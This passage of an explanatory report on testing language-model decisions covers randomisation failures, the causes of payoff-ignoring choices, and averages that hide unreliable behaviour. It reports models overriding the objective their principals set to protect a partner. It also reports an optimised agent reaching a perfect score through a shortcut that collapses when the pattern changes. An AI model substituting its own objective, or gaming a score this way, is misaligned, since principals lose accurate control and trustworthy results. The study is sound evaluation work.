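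| Row plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, so Column expects the same payoff from either action. Column plays Left one time in eight, so Row expects $18.75 from either Top or Bottom. Raising the $80 prize would change Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's.

Against a Column player who follows the equilibrium, every choice by Row has zero regret, so a tester who scored decisions one at a time would give a perfect score to a model that always played Top. The model's weakness is visible only in the pattern of its choices, which an opponent could learn and exploit.

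Foster tested six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With reasoning on, the models played Top 95 to 99.7 percent of the time, whether the payoffs were those above or scaled up. People played Top 96 percent of the time in an earlier experiment.

That may not be a mistake. The prompt described a single decision against another participant, with no instruction to randomise. Top is the better choice if the opponent plays Left more than one time in eight. GPT-6 Luna played Left 23 percent of the time as Column, and against that opponent Top would earn about $26 and Bottom about $18.

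When Foster lowered the $80 prize to $20, Gemma 4 played Top exactly half the time, as the equilibrium requires. The average looked much better than before, but the behaviour was arguably worse. Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 replies, and Foster had listed Top first in half of the prompts, so an opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted every move.

In a second task, the model had no opponent and was told to choose one letter with a given probability, such as one third. With reasoning on, five of the six models always or almost always chose the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, and Nemotron did so in all but 46 of 3,840 replies. This would be the best way to guess a random outcome, but the task was to produce one. Reasoning raised Qwen3.8 27B's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

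Raising the temperature pushes choices towards an even split whatever the correct probabilities are, so it isn't a reliable fix. When Gemma 4 played Column and answered without reasoning, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 increased the share of Left choices from 28.1 to 31.7 percent, further from the correct 12.5 percent.

Showing the models their earlier choices corrected some averages without making the choices random. When told to mix equally, Gemma 4 chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its ten-decision sequences. Five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. Anyone who knew the last choice could therefore usually guess the next, which the overall share of each letter would not reveal.

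The models did far better with a tool that returned a random number. Their average errors in the second task fell from 15–19 percentage points to 0.9–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. They could turn a random number into a choice with the right probability, but couldn't reliably generate the randomness themselves.

In the game, the tool helped only if the model used it. Claude Haiku 5.5 drew a number in nearly every decision, and Foster found no clear evidence that an opponent could still profit from its habits. Gemma 4 drew one in only 7 percent of the decisions with larger prizes. Across all versions of the game, an opponent who had studied Gemma 4's choices could earn about 11 percent more than in equilibrium. A principal who already knows the right probabilities can avoid much of this by stating them in the prompt and supplying the tool.

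## When the model knows the payoffs and chooses otherwise

Some of a model's bad choices are random, while others recur every time even though the model can state exactly what it is giving up. A score that counts wrong answers does not distinguish between the two, but a principal would need to fix them in very different ways.

### Four causes of a worse choice

Suppose a principal asks for as much money as possible, and the model takes a sure £40 over a sure £50. It may have misread the £50 as £5, or read both amounts correctly but compared them wrongly. It may have compared them correctly but given weight to something other than money, for example because it inferred that the £50 would come at another person's expense. Or it may have made a lapse, an occasional slip unrelated to the payoffs.

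| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Misreading the payoffs | The model gives the wrong amounts when asked for them, and chooses correctly when the prompt presents them more clearly |
| Reasoning wrongly from them | The model gives the right amounts but draws a false conclusion, and changes its choice when someone corrects it |
| Pursuing a different objective | The model gives the right amounts and the right comparison, keeps making the same choice, and stops when the thing it cares about is no longer at stake |
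| A lapse | The choice is uncommon when the same prompt is repeated, and is equally likely however much the model stands to lose |

Testers often check only whether the model understands the payoffs, which isn't enough to identify the cause of its choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo could convert points to dollars when Chen and colleagues asked it to, but it didn't reliably do so when choosing.

### Paying to protect another agent

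An experiment by Malenfant comes close to isolating a different objective. The model has a partner, and one of the partner's options is secretly unsafe. The model can choose LOCAL, which earns 0.35 for answering a simple question, or QUERY, which gives up that reward and loses a further $k$ but reveals the unsafe option so the partner can avoid it.

A script plays the partner, so each action has a certain result. If the model queries, the team succeeds. If it doesn't, the partner makes the unsafe choice and the team fails. Team success is worth 1 in total, of which the model receives a share $\alpha$. The model also gets 0.15 for its own final answer, whichever action it takes. Its private payoffs are therefore

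$$U(\text{LOCAL})=0.35+0.15=0.50\qquad\text{and}\qquad U(\text{QUERY})=0.15+\alpha-k$$

QUERY pays the model more than LOCAL when its share $\alpha$ is above the predicted boundary of $0.35+k$, where $k$ is the query cost. At a query cost of 0.10, a model maximizing its private payoff should query only if its share is above 0.45. With a share of 0.40, it would get 0.45 from QUERY and 0.50 from LOCAL.

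Changing the share affects only how the two agents divide the credit. At every cost in the experiment, from 0 to 0.40, querying makes the pair better off overall. Below the boundary, then, not querying is better for the model but worse for the pair.

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share, with 45 decisions for each. The prompt set the model's private payoff as its objective. In separate questions, each model had to work out which action had the higher payoff.

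| Model | Payoff questions correct | Chose QUERY whenever it paid less | When it paid 0.05 less | When both paid the same | When it paid 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 99.7% | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 100% | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% |
| Fable 5 | 100% | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

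Fable and Opus answered all 1,005 payoff questions correctly, so misreading probably doesn't explain their choices, and neither do random lapses. Even a model that chose at random every time would take the worse action only half the time, far less than Fable's 97.9 percent. Lapses could produce Opus's 46.3 percent, but they would also have made it sometimes choose LOCAL when QUERY paid more, which it never did in 1,215 opportunities.

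The models' stated reasons suggest an objective other than the private payoff. When QUERY paid 0.05 less, Fable typically stated both payoffs correctly and chose QUERY anyway, writing in one reply that it would "not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Opus usually followed the private payoff at this margin, but when it did query, it also tended to work out the loss correctly and accept it. Muse followed the private payoff in some explanations and cited a duty to keep the other agent safe in others.

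These explanations are weaker evidence than the choices. The prompt asked for a one-line rationale that included a "safety-or-format check", which may have suggested safety to the model. A written reason also may not be what caused the choice. Fable chose QUERY in 99 percent of all its decisions, so a habit of answering QUERY would fit its choices almost as well as a concern for safety.

Another of Malenfant's experiments is evidence against such a habit, and also against the idea that Fable always puts safety first. In it, the same model played both agents and the share stayed fixed. Fable queried 27.8 percent of the time when the query cost was 0.05, 5.6 percent at 0.15 and never at 0.40. Querying protected the partner only if the model passed on a warning and the partner acted on it, so the benefit was less certain than in the scripted version. That might justify some of the difference,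 but a principal who had seen only that version would have expected much more help from Fable than it gave.

Which model looks most rational depends on whose payoff the tester counts. Sol maximized its own payoff every time, Opus 79 percent of the time and Fable 55 percent, with ties counted as correct. The order reverses for the pair's total payoff, which Fable maximized 99 percent of the time, Opus 75 percent and Sol 50 percent.

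### How Opus could have such a small boundary error

Malenfant also reports a boundary error, which was only 0.030 for Opus. This seems to conflict with the fact that Opus took the privately worse action in nearly half the decisions where it had the chance.

The boundary error is the average distance between the predicted boundary and the point where a model switches from one action to the other. For each query cost, Malenfant estimated that point as the share at which the model's query rate passes 50 percent, using a straight line between neighbouring results. Opus queried 14.8 percent of the time just below the boundary and 100 percent of the time on it. A straight line between those two results passes 50 percent about 0.029 below the boundary, almost exactly the reported error.

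The model's choices further from the boundary don't affect this figure. Of Opus's 646 privately worse choices, only 60 came from the 405 decisions in which QUERY's payoff was 0.05 lower. The other 586 came from the 990 decisions in which querying would lose it more, so Opus made the privately worse choice in 59 percent of those. When its share was zero, so that querying brought it nothing, Opus queried about 67 percent of the time.

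Opus was therefore more willing to give up a large sum than a small one. Ordinary noise would produce the opposite pattern, because a model whose choices respond at all to payoffs makes fewer mistakes as the difference in payoff grows. Malenfant interprets this as Opus mostly following the private payoffs near the boundary and putting safety first more often when the conflict was greater.

Sol's boundary error was 0.013 and Nemotron's was 0.024. All three models therefore look similar on this measure, even though Sol and Nemotron never took the privately worse action below the boundary. Fable and Muse have no boundary error value because their query rates never fell below 50 percent. Reporting only the boundary error would miss most of the differences among these five models.

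### Cooperation that came from bad reasoning

A model that gives up money to help another player may have made a mistake. *Towards Logically Sound Natural Language Reasoning with Logic-Enhanced Language Model Agents* (Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi, 2024) reports what looks like such a mistake by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available.

The researchers had the model play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, although mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. To make the game less recognisable, the researchers called the actions B and R.

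GPT-4o cooperated in 29 of 30 runs, but human evaluators found errors about the payoffs in all but one of its 30 explanations. The researchers looked for basic errors, such as treating a payoff of 3 as higher than a payoff of 5. Given these errors, the model's cooperation may not show that it cared about the other player.

The researchers then corrected the errors automatically. A language model translated the claims in each explanation into logical statements, and a program checked them against the rules of the game. If any were false, GPT-4o received the correct facts and could either change its reasoning or stand by it. It had up to five attempts in total. Cooperation fell from 29 runs to 7, and the number of correct explanations rose from 1 to 21.

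This suggests that bad reasoning caused much of the cooperation, but the feedback may also have pushed the model towards defecting. Mensfelt and colleagues acknowledge that some feedback could have done this, such as a statement that one action has a higher guaranteed payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that action is defecting, which guarantees at least 1 point, while cooperating guarantees nothing.

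The paper's other two games give some support to this worry. In the Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt a stag get 5 points each, the best result for both, but a player who hunts it alone gets nothing. Hunting a hare guarantees at least 1 point. GPT-4o chose the stag 100 percent of the time before the feedback and 33 percent after. In Hawk-Dove, where Dove guarantees 1 point and Hawk guarantees nothing, GPT-4o played Dove every time, both before and after the feedback. So every change was towards the higher guaranteed payoff, even in the Stag Hunt, where that isn't clearly the better choice. Feedback that corrected only the false comparisons, without mentioning guarantees, would give a cleaner test.

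The same treatment would correct little in Fable's case, because Fable typically states the right payoffs before choosing the lower one. GPT-4o often cooperated based on a false payoff comparison.

### When a persona outweighs the payoff table

A prompt can also unintentionally give a model a different objective. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested this with an environmental policy game for four agents: an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or investing in clean production.

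The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, it is a Nash equilibrium for all four agents to choose the green action. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for the industrialist to pollute, the government not to regulate, the activist not to campaign and the citizen to buy cheap goods.

Some agents received a persona, a short description of their role and motives. The industrialist's persona included a preference for "profitability and flexibility" and the risk that scandals would bring harsh regulation. Other agents were told that they were players in a strategic game. The table shows the percentage of runs that reached an equilibrium when the prompt included all the payoffs.

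| Model | Harmful equilibrium: with personas | Without | Green equilibrium: with personas | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0% | 90% | 75% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 65% | 98% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 99.5% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |

Personas had the largest effect on Qwen2.5 32B, which reached the harmful equilibrium in none of 60 runs with them and in 54 of 60 without. The payoff table was the same in both conditions, and the model could usually use it without personas, so misreading the table is a poor explanation for its failure with them. Llama and Mistral failed to reach the equilibrium in both conditions, and we can't tell from these results whether they had a different objective or couldn't use the table.

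Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress choices based on payoffs. But only their prompt without personas told agents to choose "based on the payoff information provided", so that instruction could account for some or all of the change. They also wrote a prompt that kept the personas and told agents to maximise their payoffs, which could separate the two effects, but they analysed it together with six other wordings. Across all seven, the average scenario produced between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model.

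All four models did worse in the green scenarios without the personas, which also complicates the conclusion. If removing the personas had simply freed the models to follow the payoffs, they should have done at least as well. The researchers describe this as a breakdown in coordination. Another possibility is that the neutral prompt made the agents more self-interested, which happened to match the equilibrium in the 12 harmful scenarios.

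A run counts as a success only if all four agents choose the right action. If each agent followed its payoffs 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so in only 41 percent of runs. A model can therefore score zero even when many of the individual choices fit the payoffs. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about the outcomes. One lists 93 harmful equilibria for the two Qwen models without personas, while others list no harmful outcomes.

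The models are small or old by current standards, so the effect may differ in size in newer ones. A persona can act as an instruction about what to value. A principal who tells an agent to act as an environmental activist and also wants the highest payoff has asked for two things that may conflict, and a tester can't tell from a low score which one the agent failed to understand.

### Estimating preferences and errors together

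A researcher can estimate how much each of several causes contributes, rather than look for a single one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this with one formula for what a model values and another for how reliably it acts on those values.

Let $X$ be the model's own earnings, $Y$ its partner's earnings and $E$ the effect on the environment. They assume that the model's utility is

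$$U=\frac{1}{10}\left\{\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\right]-\theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E\right\}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the weight on money, and $\theta_a$ is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. The weight on inequality, $\theta_{eq}$, is positive if the model's choices favor a smaller gap between the two players and negative if they favor a larger one. The weight on the environment is $\theta_{env}$.

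For a single decision among $n$ options, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

$$P(a)=(1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}+\frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

where $\beta$ is the decision precision and $\epsilon$ is the chance of a lapse, in which the model picks any option at random. For games with several rounds, they add three more possible imperfections: giving less weight to later rounds, looking only one round ahead, and tending to repeat or avoid the last action.

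Low precision and lapses produce different patterns of error. In a choice between two options with a precision of 1, a model without lapses picks the worse option 27 percent of the time when the difference in utility is 1 and 0.7 percent of the time when it is 5. With a 10 percent lapse rate, those figures become 29 percent and 5.6 percent, and the error rate never falls below 5 percent, however large the difference gets. Researchers can therefore estimate the lapse rate from the errors that remain when the difference is large.

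Abels and colleagues estimate all of these quantities at once. They calculate how likely the observed choices would be under each combination of preferences and imperfections, and give more credence to combinations that make those choices more likely. This produces a range of plausible combinations.

The researchers tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games: paying into a public good, contributing to prevent a shared loss, and drawing on a shared resource. Each game had 500 scenarios, and the models played 100 of these ten times each to measure how much their choices varied. The prompt disclosed the rule the scripted partner would follow, so the models didn't have to guess what it would do.

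The same models also completed 15 preference tests, many based on tests economists use with people, such as dividing money between oneself and someone else. With no persona, all three models appeared generous in these tests, giving their partner's earnings about the same weight as their own and giving the environment a high weight. In the games, however, almost all the weight they gave to money went to their own earnings, and they gave the environment much less weight.

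The researchers then used the preferences from the tests to predict choices in the final round of each game. There were no later rounds to plan for, so limited planning couldn't explain any difference between the predicted and actual choices. All three models still earned more for themselves in all three games than the tests implied. In the public goods game, Muse and Qwen kept high payoffs for themselves and left their partner with low ones, although the tests had predicted a more even split.

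Agents' choices in one game predicted their choices in another better than a standard preference test did. When the researchers gave language models personas with specified preferences, a predictive model fitted to choices in one game was, in most comparisons, at least as accurate in another game as the assumption that the agent would pursue its persona's preferences perfectly. A principal who wants to predict an agent's behavior would therefore do better to watch it in a similar task than to give it a standard preference test.

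The full model, which estimated both preferences and errors, also predicted choices in new scenarios better than two simpler versions. One fixed the preferences at those in the persona and estimated only the errors, and the other estimated the preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions. So at least some of the departures from the personas' instructions were systematic enough to predict.

An estimated preference may apply to only one kind of task. When a model was given a persona that valued only the environment, the average estimated weight was 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss and 0.423 in the game about a shared resource. In the resource game, taking less can both protect the resource and increase a player's own earnings, so the same choice may fit either motive, which may make the weights harder to separate.

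### Can a preference excuse any choice?

The estimates depend on assumptions that can't be fully tested using the choices alone. A player that contributes little may not care about its partner, may be thinking only one round ahead, or may put little value on later benefits. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from errors.

The separation of preferences from errors depends partly on decisions the researchers made before seeing the data. Doubling every weight in the utility function and halving the precision would leave all the choice probabilities unchanged, so the researchers required the weights on money, inequality and the environment to add up to 1, ignoring the sign of the inequality weight. They also assumed in advance that large errors are unlikely. When the choices fit two explanations equally well, the method therefore tends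 to attribute them to an unusual preference instead of a mistake.

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that different explanations predict the same data. In its extreme form, it makes irrationality impossible to detect, because a researcher can always write a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the model picked and 0 to everything else. A model that takes £40 over £50 would then count as preferring smaller sums. Risk aversion is also a preference, but many principals share it, while hardly any want less money for its own sake.

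Restricting what a preference can be about rules out many of these justifications. If utility may depend only on the results of a choice, a preference for first options can't justify always picking the first option. Requiring preferences to stay the same from one decision to the next rules out more.

Opus's choices show why that second requirement matters. Opus gave up 0.35 or more to protect its partner about 67 percent of the time, but gave up 0.05 for the same protection only about 15 percent of the time. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff can't explain this, because any weight large enough to justify the larger sacrifice would also justify the smaller one. A researcher could still invent a preference that fits, such as caring about the partner's safety only when protecting it takes a large sacrifice, but few principals would recognise that as a reason.

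Fable easily passes this consistency check because it almost always queried. To test whether safety was its motive, a tester could keep the private payoffs the same and tell the model that all of its partner's options are safe. If Fable was protecting its partner, it should then switch to LOCAL whenever LOCAL has the higher payoff, so safety would no longer be a plausible explanation if it kept choosing QUERY.

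## How good averages hide bad decisions

If an agent chooses correctly 98 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes $n$ decisions without a mistake is $0.98^n$. That is 82 percent for ten decisions and 13 percent for a hundred. To have a 90 percent chance of getting all of a hundred decisions right, the agent would need to choose correctly about 99.9 percent of the time.

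*ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the same formula for repeated runs of one task, but notes that real runs often depart from it because they aren't independent. For example, errors may come in bunches. An agent with a 2 percent error rate averages two mistakes per hundred decisions, but if its mistakes always came twenty at a time, nine out of ten batches of a hundred would contain none.

*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports that when models had many items to process in one prompt, some made many mistakes in a few runs, while others made fewer mistakes per run but in more runs. A principal who has to redo a whole batch after a single error would prefer the mistakes concentrated in a few runs, while one who can tolerate two mistakes in a batch but not twenty would prefer them spread out.

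### Random errors and fixed errors

Two agents can both be right 98 percent of the time on menus of two options but make different kinds of errors. The random-error agent has a 2 percent chance of picking the worse option every time it chooses, whatever the menu, so asking it the same question again will usually correct an error. The fixed-error agent always picks the worse option on 2 percent of menus and never on the rest, so asking again doesn't help.

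| | Random-error agent | Fixed-error agent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal-choice rate | 98% | 98% |
| Chance of no mistakes on 100 menus drawn at random | 13% | 13% |
| Chance of no mistakes on one menu faced 100 times | 13% | 98% |
| Menus where two runs give different answers | 3.92% | 0% |
| Menus where two runs are both wrong | 0.04% | 2% |
| Menus where a majority of five runs is wrong | 0.008% | 2% |

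A test that presents each menu once can't tell these agents apart. But a principal could make the random-error agent far more reliable by running it five times and taking the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.02^k\,0.98^{5-k}\approx 0.00008$$

That is about 8 errors in 100,000. The fixed-error agent would give the same wrong answer all five times, but its errors are easier to find. If the menus it gets wrong share a visible feature, such as prices in a foreign currency, the principal can keep them away from the agent.

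Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure how repeatable an agent's results are. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

With enough runs, the random-error agent would score 0.92 and the fixed-error agent a perfect 1. An agent that got everything wrong every time would also score 1, so the measure needs to be reported alongside accuracy. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) instead uses the share of a model's total error that comes from variation between runs. For squared error, that share is 98 percent for the random-error agent and zero for the fixed-error agent.

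Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service, with the temperature set to 0 for every model that supported it. Agents that could solve a task still often failed to solve it every time, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of new releases. These tasks involve long series of actions, so agents may be more consistent when choosing from a short list of options.

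### When voting helps

Liu (2026) proved in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two runs per question are enough to put limits on the accuracy of a majority vote. The result assumes that each question has two possible answers and that runs on the same question are independent. Let $d$ be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two runs is right, and $w$ the share on which both are wrong. If $d>2w$, a majority vote of three runs will be more accurate overall than a single run. Whatever $w$ is, the three-run vote can't change accuracy by more than $d/2$.

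Liu tested three small models on yes-or-no questions. On one task, Qwen2.5 7B at a temperature of 0.2 gave one right and one wrong answer on only about 0.6 percent of the questions, so voting could barely help. Phi-4-mini, at a temperature of 2 and with the wording varied between runs, gained 4.65 percentage points from voting over three runs.

Voting can change which model is more accurate. Phi-4-mini at a temperature of 2 was 0.86 points less accurate than Llama 3.1 8B at 0.2 with one run per question, but 1.04 points more accurate with five votes. A tester who ranks agents by single runs may therefore recommend the wrong one to a principal who plans to use voting.

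Voting lowers accuracy on menus where an agent is usually wrong. If it picks the right option 40 percent of the time, a majority of five is right only 32 percent of the time. These losses can offset the gains on other menus. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal documents, taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points.

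Combining different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, less than the 90.5 percent the best model scored alone. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only a few models give.

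Repeating an identical prompt can also make a position bias look like a fixed error. *Latent Coherence* (2026) uses three wordings of each question to separate noise in probability estimates, which averages out across wordings, from inconsistency between the judgments themselves, which remains under all of them. A tester could do the same with menus by varying the wording and the order of the options.

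### Means that describe none of the runs

In an experiment from *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model had to pass arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60 percent of the time and peer B 50 percent. The model had to learn these rates from the peers' records, so the experiment tests learning as well as choice. Each of three models, including GPT-5, completed 30 runs of 50 questions.

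In most runs, the number of questions sent to A was close to either 0 or 50. The models tended to settle on one peer within the first few questions and stay with it, even if it was the worse one.

Suppose half the runs settle on A and half on B. The averages are then 25 questions to each peer and a 55 percent success rate, the same as for an agent that tosses a coin every time, even though none of these runs divides its questions evenly. The coin-tossing agent's expected success rate is 55 percent in every run, but an agent that settles on one peer has an expected rate of either 60 or 50 percent, and a principal who uses it once will get only one of those.

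Choi and colleagues found almost exactly this split for Qwen2.5 7B in a version where one peer was right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. In half of the runs, the model still sent most questions to the worse peer in the last ten rounds. Giving it a standard formula for balancing trial and reward lowered the share of such runs to 23.3 percent. When a calculator worked out the formula's scores for the model, the share fell to zero. The average number of questions sent to each peer would not have shown that the model ended half the runs favoring the worse one.

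Totals can also hide changes in individual answers. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a language model twice recommended a political party to each of 6,022 survey respondents. The two recommendations differed for 15 percent of respondents, about 900 people, but the changes cancelled out, so the totals for each party were practically identical. The study concludes that there is no cause for concern about reliability. That is reasonable for its question of whether the model favours certain parties, but the totals do not show whether each person would get the same advice again.

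Many evaluations couldn't detect the bad decisions that a good average hides. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), studies of agents often report only the single-attempt success rate, and too often they base it on one run.

### Easy menus and hard ones

An average over menus depends on which menus the tester includes. For the seven models with public weights that Buchanan and Foster tested, the order of the options determined none of the choices on menus with a dominated portfolio, but 14 and 42 percent of the choices on the other two types of menu. With equal numbers of each type, the average is about 19 percent. If 90 percent of the menus had a dominated portfolio and the rest were split evenly between the other two types, the average for the same models would be under 3 percent.

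Averages taken from real use can mislead even more, because agents may face different menus. Suppose agent X is right on 99 percent of easy menus and 80 percent of hard ones, while agent Y is right on 98 percent and 75 percent. X is better at both. But if 80 percent of X's menus are hard and 20 percent of Y's are, X averages about 84 percent and Y about 93 percent.

A poor result in one category can also persist when an agent tries again. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on analytical tasks in three tiers, labelled "go", "divert" and "stop", with three attempts at each task. In the "divert" tier, 11 of 13 agents didn't get any task right three times out of three. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did this on 11.1 percent of the tasks. Some agents were more consistent in other tiers. GPT-6 Astra, for example, was right on all three attempts at every "stop" task it got right at least once.

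An average can also hide the effect of the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that average utility was near zero or slightly positive when the penalty for a wrong answer was very low, but strongly negative at higher penalties. Regret rose steadily with the penalty, so much of the loss was avoidable. An average over all penalty levels would depend mostly on how many high penalties the tester included.

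### Groups and pairs of agents

Suppose a thousand principals face the same menu. If each uses a random-error agent, about 20 will get the wrong option. If they all use copies of the fixed-error agent, there is a 98 percent chance that none will get the wrong option and a 2 percent chance that all of them will. The average number of wrong choices is 20 in both cases.

An average over agents therefore needs to come with a measure of how much the agents differ. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people in a network played a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours over many rounds. They tested whether the models behave like people, so the results don't show which was more rational.

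The study first compared nine models and kept a version of Llama 4 because its average was closest to the human one. Some of the agreement between the averages is therefore due to selection. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as in the human experiment.

On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 36.8 percent of rounds on average, and agents in 29.1 percent. Cooperation rates varied much more among people, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points between individuals, compared with 6.9 points for agents. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, the spread was nearly the same for agents and people.

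The agents also followed different rules from people. Among players on the grid who had defected in the previous round, what their neighbours had just done affected the agents' chance of cooperating in the opposite direction to people's. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random choosers made the group more like people in some respects, but the difference in rules remained. A principal who wanted to predict what the group would do after a change in the payoffs would need to know those rules, because the old average might no longer hold.

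*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result for pairs. All 800 agents in the study used Llama 3.3 70B, with personas that made them cautious, neutral or bold. Each agent chose one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations offered larger rewards but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The agents knew about the rewards but had to learn the risk. Paired agents chose separately, and the midpoint of their choices determined the outcome for both.

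On average, paired agents moved towards each other, as people had in the same task. But people adjusted more when they were further from their partner, and they also responded to their partner's last move. The agents responded only about a fifth as strongly to distance, and the researchers detected no response to the partner's last move.

The cautious agent also moved further than the bold one, the reverse of what people did. Choosing alone, cautious agents averaged location 3.1 and bold agents 7.2. A mixed pair would have averaged about 5.1 if neither had moved, but the actual average was 5.7. A principal who added a cautious agent to restrain a bold one would have got less restraint than expected.

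The average reward hides another difference between the pairs.

| Pair | Average reward per trial | Trials ending in capture |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and bold | 15.69 | 56.0% |
| Bold and neutral | 15.79 | 43.7% |
| Bold and cautious | 15.86 | 41.7% |
| Neutral and cautious | 11.48 | 25.5% |

The three types of pair that included a bold agent earned almost the same, but the predator caught two bold agents much more often than a bold agent with a cautious partner. That difference should matter to anyone who dislikes risk.

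### A perfect score that depended on a coincidence

Another experiment by Malenfant shows how an agent can reach a perfect average by a method that fails elsewhere. It uses the game in which an agent can pay to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe, but the same model plays both agents. The team succeeds only if both agents choose the best safe option.

Malenfant used a method called GEPA to improve the models' instructions. The model reviews its earlier attempts and their scores, then proposes new instructions and tests them. With the resulting instructions, Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, and it paid for information at 0.3 percent of opportunities, down from 51.1 percent.

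This happened because the unsafe option always had the highest visible value. This pattern wasn't in any prompt, but the model could learn it over many episodes. All three sets of instructions that Muse produced included a rule to treat the highest-value option as unsafe and take the next highest.

Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed how the unsafe option related to visible value. Muse's team success fell to 12.5 percent when the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, and to zero when the lowest-value option was the unsafe one. With its original instructions, Muse achieved 89.1 percent in the first version and 100 percent in the second. The 100 percent is less impressive because taking the highest-value option is always right in that version.

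The shortcut wasn't irrational in the original game. Under Malenfant's payoffs, two agents that both paid for information and used it correctly would score 0.55, while two that knew the pattern could skip the payment, also collect the reward for local work, and score 1. The perfect score therefore doesn't show that Muse had become better at looking for hidden dangers.

An average over sets of instructions can also mislead, as the results for Claude Opus 4.8 show. With each of its three new sets, the model had a 100 percent success rate in the original game, but it paid for information every time with one set and almost never with the other two. Once the unsafe option no longer depended on visible value, the success rates were 100, 12.5 and 12.5 percent, so the average of 41.7 percent doesn't describe any of the three sets.

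Malenfant also tried a training method that uses groups of episodes with identical visible text but different unsafe options, so no rule based on the text alone can succeed in every episode of a group. With the instructions this method produced, Muse paid for information every time, and its team success was 100 percent in all three versions of the game.

### When the average is the right number

When an agent makes many independent choices with small stakes, a principal needs to know little beyond the average result. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 purchases, each with a 2 percent chance of wasting £1. The expected loss is £200 and the standard deviation is £14, so the total will almost certainly be between £150 and £250, whichever purchases go wrong.

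Another agent might have the same average loss of 2p per purchase because it has a 1 in 500,000 chance of wasting £10,000 each time. Over 10,000 purchases, it will probably lose nothing, but there is about a 2 percent chance that it will lose £10,000 or more. A large company with many such agents could reasonably treat the two as equal, but a household couldn't.

The average is also a poor guide when one decision affects how much the agent can stake on the next. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models a task with ten red and blue boxes, one of which held a coin. The models saw how many boxes there were of each colour and bet a share of their points on one colour. People bet more cautiously when the odds were weaker, but OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 percent of their points whether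 the more common colour had six boxes or nine. These two still had the highest total scores of the five models, closest to those of a strategy that maximises expected utility.

An agent that wants the highest average final holding should bet heavily whenever it is more likely to win than lose an even-money bet. But suppose it starts with £100 and makes 20 bets, each time staking 90 percent of what it has left on a 60 percent chance of winning an equal amount. Its average final holding is about £2,740, yet in a typical sequence of 12 wins and 8 losses it ends with less than a penny. Its chance of finishing with more than £100 is only 5 percent, and those rare successes account for the high average.

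### What to report beside the mean

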